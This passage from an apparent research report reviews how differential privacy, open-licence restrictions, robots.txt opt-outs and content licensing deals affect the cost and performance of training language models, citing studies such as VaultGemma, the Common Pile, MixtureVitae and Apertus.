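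The proof also assumes a very powerful attacker. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the problem to this assumption rather than to DP-SGD as an algorithm. Users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers, but *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that DP-SGD makes its developer add enough noise to protect against someone who has the model's parameters. A weaker guarantee that covers only the answers might need less noise. It would not suit an open model such as VaultGemma, whose parameters anyone can download, or a developer worried that the parameters could be stolen.

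No larger language model pretrained with differential privacy seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first of its size, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. A company could have trained a larger one without releasing it. VaultGemma used about 1,600 times less compute than the largest known training run, so the private scaling laws remain untested near frontier scale. Developers who want a more capable private model usually start from an ordinary pretrained model and add noise only during fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

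## Whether private fine-tuning on a public base model avoids the cost

In private fine-tuning, a developer pretrains a model on public text without noise, then fine-tunes it on sensitive text with DP-SGD. For example, a company could take a model that has learned grammar and general knowledge from the web and privately fine-tune it on its customers' chat messages. If the base model has already learned most of what the task requires, this method often loses little performance, and larger base models usually lose less.

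### Early results

The first good evidence comes from *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021), which compared models of different sizes on two tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In DART, it turns table entries into sentences, and the BLEU score measures their overlap with human-written ones.

| Model | Parameters | Task and ε | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning | Drop |
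|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | MNLI, 6.7 | 87.6 | 83.5 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | MNLI, 6.7 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | DART, 6.8 | 47.1 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | DART, 6.8 | 47.5 | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | DART, 6.8 | 48.1 | 43.8 | 4.3 |

Private fine-tuning lowered the larger models' scores by fewer points on both tasks. The drop looks worse when measured in model size. Privately fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large barely beats ordinary RoBERTa-Base, which is about a third as large, and privately fine-tuned GPT-2 XL scores below ordinary GPT-2 Medium, which has less than a quarter as many parameters.

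In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues also found that larger models did better. At ε = 3, RoBERTa-Large scored 86.4 on MNLI and RoBERTa-Base scored 82.5. The researchers tuned the training settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the others, so tuning did not favor the larger models. Pretraining raised GPT-2's BLEU score from 24 to 63 on a restaurant-description task at ε = 8.

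In their dialogue experiment, however, a base model suited to the task helped more than a larger one. With perplexity converted to loss, privacy at ε = 3 added 0.28 to the loss of GPT-2 and 0.29 to that of GPT-2 Medium, which is nearly three times as large. It added only 0.21 to the loss of DialoGPT-medium, which is the same size as GPT-2 Medium but had also been trained on online conversations.

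Image models showed the same dependence on pretraining. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, pretrained a model on 4 billion labelled images and privately fine-tuned its last layer on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. It classified 86.7% of images correctly at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% without privacy. The best model they trained privately from scratch reached 32.4% at ε = 8. Deeper networks also did better after private fine-tuning.

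### Why extra parameters do less harm here

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, which is why private pretraining favours small models. But a good base model needs only a small change during fine-tuning, concentrated in a few directions (particular combinations of changes to the parameters). Li, Liu and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the gradient when a language model is fine-tuned (*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, 2022). Noise in the remaining directions still moves the parameters, but it hardly affects the loss.

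They proved a version of this for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. Suppose that the gradient left over after removing the k most important directions shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c), with c above 1/2. The extra loss on the training data is then at most proportional to

(√ln(1/δ) / (ε × n))^(2c/(1 + 2c))

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the small allowance for failure in the privacy guarantee. The number of parameters does not appear. If c = 1, ten times as many examples cut the limit to about a fifth. Neural networks are not convex, so the proof offers only a possible explanation of the experiments.

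This explains why larger models need not do worse, but not why they do better. One likely reason, which Yu and colleagues mention, is that larger pretrained models can learn a new task by changing their parameters along fewer independent directions, as earlier work found.

Larger models still have a disadvantage in private fine-tuning. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) applies a result from random matrix theory to a layer with m rows and n columns. If the noise on each entry has standard deviation σ, a direction in the gradient is detectable only if its strength exceeds σ × (mn)^(1/4). In a square layer, that threshold grows with the square root of the width, so a wider model could lose weak signals that a narrower one would keep. Yu and colleagues also acknowledged that their "large" models might be too small to show where the drawbacks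 of size outweigh the benefits.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, private fine-tuning scores had largely stopped improving on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes MNLI. Dadsetan and Rudzicz therefore tried to reach the same scores with less compute, testing models of up to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment on film reviews, training with noise reached about the same loss as training with clipping alone, but took longer. The extra compute matters little if fine-tuning is a small part of the total. If fine-tuning normally takes 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, a 100-fold increase adds only about 10% to the total.

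Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZero*, fine-tuned models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters under a different guarantee, PAC privacy. Their method picks half of a pool of records and hides which half it picked. In its strictest version, an attacker can do no better than guess whether a given record was in that half, yet the models scored within 2 points of a non-private version of the same training method. However, every record in the pool can influence the updates, so the method does not protect a person in the pool the way differential privacy would.

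The clearest recent evidence on base models comes from a medical study, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. The scores below are averages over the datasets, on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

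| Starting point | Fine-tuning without privacy | Fine-tuning at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Everyday images with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Everyday images without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained without privacy | 87.1 | 82.1 |

The four pretrained models were within 3 points of each other without differential privacy, but 15 points apart at ε ≤ 1. The choice of base model mattered most on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. There, the model pretrained on labelled everyday images fell from 88.5 to 59.4, while the one pretrained on chest X-rays fell only from 94.3 to 90.5.

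The best base model was pretrained on hospital patients' X-rays. Making the pretraining private to protect those patients too lowered performance by another 5 points at ε ≤ 1. The resulting model still beat both models pretrained on everyday images, so a guarantee that covers both stages can be practical in a narrow field with a large, relevant dataset. This does not show that the same approach would work for a general language model, which has far more to learn.

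### Private fine-tuning teaches few new facts

The tasks in these experiments mostly rely on knowledge the model already has. In their September 2026 study, Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private fine-tuning can also add knowledge. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data contains nothing written after 2020. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI that were not in its training data. They then had it write articles on those topics and ran the automated fact check they had used on VaultGemma.

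| Model | Supported claims, AI (%) | Supported claims, science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims by 4 to 5 percentage points. Private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of that gain on science. On AI, where the topics were newer, it kept about a fifth at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 on AI was not consistently significant. But human raters found the same pattern in a sample of 30 topics. Among the more accurate articles, they judged 54% of the ordinary model's claims to be supported, compared with 32% for the private model at ε = 16.

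The private model made false claims about what it had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out, and tended to repeat the same ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that privacy noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. Knowledge from pretraining remained largely intact.

A developer who compares only the models' losses could wrongly conclude that private training does no harm. At ε = 16, the private model often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary model, but it made more false claims.

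Private fine-tuning works better for training a model to sort messages or write in a certain style than for teaching it the contents of a company's files. A larger base model may already have learned more of the relevant facts, but it cannot have learned those that appear only in private records.

### Public text can still be personal

The main objection to this approach is that it leaves the pretraining text unprotected. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, give the example of a company that privately fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1, a very strict guarantee. A user named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that the guarantee holds, because the number came from the web text used in pretraining. The company is invented, but Peter W. is a real person whose number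 GPT-2 had memorised. He had posted it years earlier alongside technical documents in a report to the government.

Some public training data comes from people who never chose to publish it. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a chat about sensitive political topics, and the participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that calling a model "privacy-preserving" when only its fine-tuning is private misleads people and could damage trust in proper uses of differential privacy, such as in a census.

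They also question whether the good test results would carry over to sensitive data, because many benchmarks closely resemble the pretraining data. For example, every category in CIFAR-10, a popular image test, also appears in ImageNet, which researchers often use for pretraining. The largest base models are also too big to run on a phone or laptop, so people have to send their data to a company's servers to use them.

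Yu and colleagues defend private fine-tuning by pointing out that when a base model is already public, any harm to the people in its training data has already occurred, so fine-tuning it privately adds little further risk for them. This argument is reasonable for a hospital that downloads an open model, but it doesn't apply to a frontier developer that scrapes the web to train its next model.

A second reply is that whoever published the information caused the leak. Tramèr and colleagues respond that a model can spread it much further, and compare this to doxing, in which someone gathers scattered personal details and posts them publicly. The defenders' position on the benchmarks has improved, since the chest X-ray results show that private fine-tuning can work on specialised medical data, though the best results came from pretraining on similar patient data.

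Tramèr and colleagues make a moral argument, not a legal one, but the GDPR's coverage of public information supports it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large web-scraped dataset, adds that data a scraper can reach is not necessarily "publicly available" in the legal sense, and that "vacuuming" up the internet conflicts with data minimisation.

### Choosing better public data

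One response is to pretrain on more carefully chosen text. In October 2026, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, described a way to choose it without revealing the private data:

1. Train a small model on each public source.
2. Blend the models' predictions, giving each source a weight.
3. Use DP-SGD to adjust the weights until the blend predicts a sample of the private text well.
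4. Pretrain a larger model on the public sources in those proportions.
5. Fine-tune it privately on the rest of the private text.

With 16 sources, the third step adds noise to 16 numbers instead of millions. The two private steps use different people's data, so the overall ε is the larger of the two values, not their sum.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 80,000 emails sent by 148 Enron employees. The public text came from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and the final model had 355 million parameters. At ε = 1, the chosen mixture gave a perplexity of 16.8 and equal weights gave 19.9, a difference in loss of 0.17. With equal weights, loosening the privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 5 reduced the loss by only about half as much.

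The choice of public data can itself leak private information. In a related experiment with chest X-rays, an audit of weights chosen without noise found leakage equivalent to an ε of at least 5.6. With noise, the highest figure was 0.13.

The study did not compare these models with one pretrained on an ordinary web crawl, so it does not show how much performance a developer would lose by avoiding web-crawled data. An open licence also resolves copyright but not privacy, because openly licensed text can still describe real people.

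### Guarantees for each person

In the Enron experiment, Chen and colleagues protected all of a person's sent emails together, which is practical when a company knows who sent each message. But they had to leave out received and forwarded emails because these can contain text by several people. People who are only mentioned in the emails get no privacy guarantee.

Most of the other studies protected units smaller than a person's full data. Ramesh and colleagues protected sequences of 512 tokens, and the chest X-ray study protected single images. As with VaultGemma, the reported losses therefore understate the loss from protecting each person.

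### Synthetic training text

A developer can also privately fine-tune a model on sensitive records, have it write new records in the same style, and train other models on this synthetic text. Anything computed from the output of a differentially private process keeps the same guarantee, so only the model that generates the text needs to be trained with noise. The developer can then train a much larger model on that text in the ordinary way, without using up more of the privacy budget.

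However, errors in the synthetic text pass into every model trained on it. Ramesh and colleagues modelled their Wikipedia experiment partly on this use, and the results suggest that synthetic records would preserve style and common patterns better than rare facts. Repeated false claims are a particular concern because a model learns repeated statements more easily. The privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive records, so if the generator memorised someone's details during pretraining, it can reproduce them in the synthetic text.

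### Which legal duties this could satisfy

Private fine-tuning is most useful for meeting legal duties for data that a company adds later, such as customer messages or patient records. It is a plausible "appropriate technical measure" under Article 25 of the GDPR, especially if the guarantee covers each person and ε is small. It could also help a company argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the risk to users. Because the losses on familiar tasks are small, the company would find it harder to reject the technique on the grounds that it hurts performance too much.

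Private fine-tuning, like private pretraining, does not by itself limit what a company collects. Li, Tramèr and colleagues hoped it would let organisations collect less, since it needs a much smaller amount of sensitive data than private training from scratch. They also warned that its success could encourage companies to collect more.

Private fine-tuning satisfies none of the developer's duties for the web crawl, so those on legal basis, minimisation, objections, erasure and copyright opt-outs still apply in full.

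## Whether openly licensed and opted-in text keeps pace with the open web

Copyright can restrict developers to text from sites that haven't opted out or, much more severely, to openly licensed text. In January 2025, dropping the sites that had opted out removed about 8% of the tokens from a large collection of English web pages. Training only on openly licensed text excludes, by a rough estimate, more than 99% of public text. Respecting opt-outs has had no measurable effect on the general performance of small models, but using only openly licensed text lowers test scores, and the shortfall grows with model size.

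### The supply of openly licensed text

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They believed it was the largest collection of purely openly licensed text when they released it. The collection includes research papers, US patents going back to 1782, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, wikis, free textbooks and program code. They also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos from about 2,000 hand-picked channels.

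Ordinary web pages, which supply most of the training text for other models, are harder to use. The researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with a suitable Creative Commons notice. Because such a notice may apply only to a single photograph on the page, they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those that licensed everything on the site.

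They also had to guard against "license laundering", where someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, so they left out several popular sources, including YouTube Commons, a ready-made collection of video transcripts. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also excluded text generated by language models, because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

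Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence years ago was probably not thinking of language models, but point out that most open licences cover uses "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised".

The supply of openly licensed text is small compared with the web. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) puts the training dataset made from the Common Pile at about 1 trillion tokens and the multilingual Common Corpus at about 2 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total stock of usable public text at 300 trillion tokens.

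At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, 2 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/400 of the largest known training run. Training on the text four times raises that to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP with little loss of quality. Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, a developer that used each of its 2 trillion tokens once could not match a compute-optimal run of the largest known size, however much compute it used. If four passes were as good as four times as much fresh text, the developer could match that run, but only with about seven times its compute and a model of some 70 trillion parameters, which would be far too expensive to use. These figures are based on the assumption that licensed text is as good as other text, and they include only the text researchers have collected so far.

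### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues first tested their text at small scale. They cleaned it, gave the better sources more weight, and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of the result. They then trained identical models on other datasets. On every test, their model beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections.

The model trained on FineWeb, the general collection of unlicensed web text from which FineWeb-Edu comes, did best on most tests, but the openly licensed model did best on ARC and MMLU, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions. This is probably because the Common Pile contains so much scientific writing. The openly licensed model was clearly worse at everyday common sense and did badly on HellaSwag, the test of continuing a passage. Earlier work found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and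 text about hobbies and sports. Few people publish such text under an open licence.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, named Comma. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. It beat older models of the same size and token budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests and was especially good at programming. It again trailed on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects.

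Kandpal and colleagues trained the second model on 2 trillion tokens by going through roughly the same mixture twice. The model was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models trained on as much unlicensed text. But its training used some sources up to 16 times, well past the point where repeated text loses much of its value. The researchers expect a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens to do better.

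The other models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved to much longer training. Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger than Comma, trained on 36 trillion tokens and outperformed the second Comma model on most tests. It also used about 20 times as much compute and benefited from newer methods, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of licensing. But a developer limited to open licences could not easily train on that much text, because reaching 36 trillion tokens with Comma's mixture would require more than 200 passes over the most heavily repeated sources.

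The Comma results therefore support training on openly licensed text at 2023 training budgets. They don't establish a trend with model size, because the 1.7-billion and 7-billion-parameter models were trained on different amounts of text and compared with different baselines.

### Nine datasets at four model sizes

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on each of nine datasets, using the same model design, settings and number of tokens (300 billion) each time. Six of the datasets contain text with mixed or unspecified licences. The other three are the English part of Common Corpus, the Comma dataset and MixtureVitae.

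The table shows scores for the largest models. It lists MMLU and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) separately because they strongly affect MixtureVitae's result.

| Training data | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonSenseQA | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (unrestricted) | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Comma dataset | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
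| Common Corpus (English) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Random guessing | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

FineWeb-Edu was not the best unrestricted dataset. Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered and partly rewritten web crawl, averaged 0.64.

The Comma dataset and Common Corpus trailed all six unrestricted datasets at every model size, and gaps between datasets generally widened as the models grew. The widening may mean that legal limits hurt larger models more, but part of it probably comes from the tests. Very small models are close to guessing on many of the questions, so better training data can do little to raise their scores. A wider gap in scores therefore does not by itself mean that the compute multiplier has grown.

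The scores allow a crude estimate of the multiplier at the largest size. Training the FineWeb-Edu model on 1 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion raised its average from 0.57 to 0.60. The Comma model trailed by about twice that much, so at the same rate of improvement it would need roughly ten times as much compute to catch up. Gains usually slow down, which would raise the figure. But a developer with more compute would also train a larger model, which is more efficient than training a small one for longer.

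The gap probably comes from the kind of text in the Comma dataset. The amount of text cannot explain it, because the dataset can easily supply 300 billion tokens. The Comma model scored 0.53 on HellaSwag and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 0.67, which fits the shortage of informal writing that Kandpal and colleagues described. If missing kinds of text add a constant amount to the loss, the compute multiplier will rise with scale even before the developer runs out of tokens.

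The training settings may also slightly favour FineWeb-Edu, because the researchers tuned them on that dataset and one other before using them for all nine. They trained one model per dataset at each size, so small differences between datasets may be due to chance.

### Why MixtureVitae climbed

MixtureVitae ranked eighth of the nine datasets at 0.13 billion parameters, seventh at 0.4 billion, fifth at 1.3 billion and fourth at 1.7 billion. A developer that tested it only on the smallest model would probably have rejected it. Taken at face value, this rise in rank suggests that the performance lost by avoiding unlicensed text can shrink as models grow.

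Most of the final result depends on the two tests shown separately in the table. On the other nine, MixtureVitae is closer to the Comma dataset than to FineWeb-Edu. The middle of the ranking is sensitive to which tests are included. Leaving out CommonSenseQA alone would drop MixtureVitae from fourth place to seventh, while leaving out HellaSwag would lift it to third.

The FineWeb-Edu model scored about as well as random guessing on both MMLU and CommonSenseQA. It may have learned some of the answers but be unable to handle the question format. MixtureVitae contains a lot of instruction data (worked problems, questions with answers and requests with responses), and Nguyen and colleagues rewrote part of it as multiple-choice questions. Nezhurina and colleagues note that the two datasets with the best MMLU scores, MixtureVitae and Nemotron-CC-HQ, both contain a lot of this kind of material.

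Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction data by training models on 100 billion tokens with parts of the dataset removed.

| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| All of MixtureVitae | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Without web text | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Without instruction and mathematics data | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Removing the web text made little difference, but removing the instruction and mathematics data eliminated nearly all mathematical ability. After 300 billion tokens of training, the full dataset gave a mathematics score of 0.53, compared with 0.06 for the Comma dataset and 0.03 or less for the unrestricted web datasets. The high scores persisted after test questions that overlapped with the training data were removed.

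This advantage is real, but it comes mainly from adding exercises to pretraining, which developers of unrestricted models can also do. A fair test of how much a model loses by training only on licensed text would compare licensed and unlicensed text with the same exercises added to both. The closest available comparison is with Nemotron-CC-HQ, which leads MixtureVitae by 0.08.

### Whether synthetic text counts as licensed

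Language models generated much of MixtureVitae's instruction data. Nguyen and colleagues accept such text if the model has a permissive licence and the starting material was permissively licensed or in the public domain, and they place it in their lowest-risk category alongside public-domain works. Kandpal and colleagues exclude such model-generated text.

The disagreement is about what a model's licence covers. A company that releases a model under a permissive licence gives up its own claims, but it can't give away rights in the books and articles the model was trained on. If those rights extend to the model's output, the permissive licence doesn't make that output free to use. Otherwise, the output may be free to use, except where it reproduces a protected passage.

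MixtureVitae also faces an economic objection, whatever the courts decide. The models that wrote the exercises learned from huge amounts of web text, most of it probably unlicensed, so MixtureVitae benefits from that text indirectly. It shows what a developer can achieve with licensed text plus help from unrestricted models, but not what developers could achieve if all of them had to use licensed text, because the models writing the exercises would then be weaker.

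MixtureVitae is less strict than the Common Pile in other respects. It includes YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected. Part of its web text comes from pages that mention a permissive licence and contain no phrase such as "all rights reserved", a method that can mistake the licence of a credited photograph for the licence of the whole page. It also includes government websites without an explicit licence, because Nguyen and colleagues argue that copying them is fair use under US law. They describe the dataset as "risk-mitigated" for this reason, and it would not meet a strict requirement to use only openly licensed text.

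A strict developer therefore gets something like the Comma result, which is well behind models trained on unrestricted text at every size tested. A developer that accepts synthetic text and some legal risk can come much closer to those models, at least at 1.7 billion parameters.

### Dropping sites that opted out

Opt-outs and open licences are separate systems and sometimes conflict. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, blocks AI crawlers, but its users' posts carry an open licence and appear in the Common Pile. A developer that strictly follows robots.txt would leave out text that its writers have allowed anyone to use.

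Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, introduced the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between models trained on data that respects opt-outs and models trained on data that doesn't. They started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every page from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked at least one AI crawler on a list. This was stricter than usual because web archives generally follow only the rules in force when they copy a page. The filter removed 8% of the tokens, and news, science and health sites were among the largest losses.

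They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each version. Across ten tests of general knowledge and language, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. The compliant model's lead comes from one test with two possible answers to each question. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3, but neither difference is meaningful.

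The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant version, whether or not they had opted out. This cut about 4% more of the tokens, but the average score was 42.6. Scores did not decline even on questions about recent events and politics.

The effect is small partly because copies of the missing text remain elsewhere. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive tokens with a New York Times article. After filtering, 0.267% still did, because other sites had quoted or republished the newspaper. A robots.txt file covers only one site, so it misses these copies, even though copyright covers the work wherever it appears. If the law required developers to find and remove every copy, compliance would take more work and remove more text.

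The small loss to developers is therefore partly a sign of weak protection for publishers. The compliant model reproduced slightly less of the newspaper's text than the unrestricted one. On 1,000 factual questions based on the newspaper's articles, the compliant model answered 27.5% correctly and the unrestricted model 28.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so neither model had learned much from the articles, and the difference between them could be chance.

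### A gap in medicine

Some losses don't show in the average. After training on 100 billion tokens, the compliant model was worse at recognising facts that had appeared in tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it.

Fan and colleagues looked for further losses by adding opted-out text from one subject at a time during the last stage of training. They did this in one run of 100 billion tokens and another of 1.7 trillion. Only medical text had a consistent effect. The medical sites that had opted out included WebMD, Healthline and the publisher of the journal JAMA.

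| Total training | Test | Without opted-out medical text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | Questions from medical research papers | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| 100 billion tokens | Claims about public health and science | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Questions from medical research papers | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Claims about public health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 |

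In the long training run, adding the opted-out medical text raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Adding opted-out news or mathematics text instead changed the first score by at most 0.2 points and the second by at most 1.1, so the effect of the medical text is probably real. In the short training run, that effect was no larger than chance variation.

The evidence that the gap grows with scale is weak. Both runs used models of the same size. The long run's last stage was ten times as long as the short run's, so its model also trained on far more of the opted-out medical text. On the wider set of factual questions from which the public health claims come, the researchers describe the gap as noticeable after 100 billion tokens but less prominent after 1.7 trillion.

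Fan and colleagues warn that models this small may lack the capacity to learn much of what the missing pages contain. Larger models memorise more, so they could lose more when a specialised source disappears. Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments give some support to this concern. When they removed almost all medical text, the damage within medicine grew with model size. But opt-outs remove only some medical publishers and leave many other sources.

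Opt-outs are also becoming more common. Honoring them would have removed 5–7% of the tokens in three large web datasets in April 2024, and Fan and colleagues measured 8% in a different dataset nine months later. Both of their models had plenty of other text to train on, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of opt-outs in a shortage. In a shortage, losing 8% of the text would shrink the largest compute-optimal training run by about 15%. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit about five weeks earlier.

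### Opt-outs at 70 billion parameters

The Swiss universities that built the two *Apertus* models applied the same kind of opt-out rule at a much larger scale. They tried to retrieve the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English domains that contributed the most text, and of the top million in other languages. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages from every earlier year as well. If they couldn't obtain a file, they treated the site as usable. The rule removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

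They used only permissively licensed code. During training, they also left about 2% of the tokens out of the loss so that the model would not learn to recite whole passages. In their tests, this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had trained on 128 times, without hurting performance on other tasks.

Enough text remained to train both models on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, around an 80th of the largest known training run. The table compares the models before fine-tuning with others of similar size. The second column shows the average score on seven tests of factual knowledge, including MMLU and several tests about particular countries and cultures.

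| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

Apertus 8B matches Llama 3.1 8B on language and beats it on facts. Apertus 70B matches its Llama counterpart on language but is nearly 8 points behind on facts. Taken alone, the table suggests that compliance lowers performance much more in a large model than in a small one.

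A training problem is a more likely explanation. The developers expected the 70-billion-parameter model to improve sharply near the end of its run, as the smaller model had, but it did not. They suspect they set its learning rate too low. The larger model also scored below the smaller one on a few tests, including one about Switzerland (60.2 compared with 62.1). The same data rules applied to both models, and a shortage of good text might slow a larger model's progress but would not normally make it worse than a smaller one.

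The Apertus models differ from competing models in other ways too. About 40% of their training text is in languages other than English, which helps on some of these tests and probably hurts on others. A developer would have to train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the opted-out pages left in to isolate the effect of opt-outs on performance at this size. Respecting opt-outs did leave Apertus enough text for a run of 15 trillion tokens, several times more than the openly licensed collections contain.

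## What licences cost beside a training run

A developer can try to buy a licence for text from a site that has opted out. How licences are priced largely determines whether they take up a smaller or larger share of the developer's costs as models grow. A flat yearly fee shrinks relative to a growing training budget, but a royalty on revenue may not. Most prices reported so far are flat fees, and they are small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing.

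### Reported deals

Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list compiled by a public relations agency, covers more than 40 agreements up to late November 2026. Only about one in five has a dollar figure, and most of those figures come from press reports that the companies haven't confirmed.

| Seller and buyer | Date | Reported price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | about $60 million |
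| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | about $50 million |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | up to $50 million |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | about $13 million |
| Financial Times, OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million |
| Times of India's publisher, OpenAI | September 2026 | about $5 million |
| Indian Express Group, OpenAI | September 2026 | about $3 million |

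These eight deals come to roughly $215 million a year, split among four buyers. The largest known training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $700 million if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That excludes staff, experiments and failed runs. Total spending on computing is far higher. Anthropic's would be about $40 billion a year at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026.

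OpenAI has 24 deals on the list, and the five with a reported price cost it about $80 million a year. If the other 19 averaged $10 million each, its total would be about $270 million a year. If OpenAI spends about as much on computing as Anthropic does, $40 billion, its licences would cost less than 1% of that.

Much of this money pays for uses other than training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in such deals. Many of the newer ones let a chatbot look up current articles and show them in its answers. The closest figure to a price for training alone may be the $1–5 million a year that OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations in 2024, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026).

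### Anthropic's settlement

In July 2026, a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Silicon Canals reports that the settlement covers 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,100 each, and that rights holders claimed payment for 91% of them. The payout per claimed work is $3,127 after legal fees and other costs, according to a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

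The settlement cost about twice as much as the compute for the largest known training run. It was about three and a half times what Anthropic spent on computing in 2023, and would have been ruinous for the company then. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could afford it, as it equalled about two weeks of the company's spending.

The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, however, because it gives Anthropic no right to use the books. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only their claims over copying before late August 2025, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Anthropic also says it didn't use those files to train any model it has released commercially.

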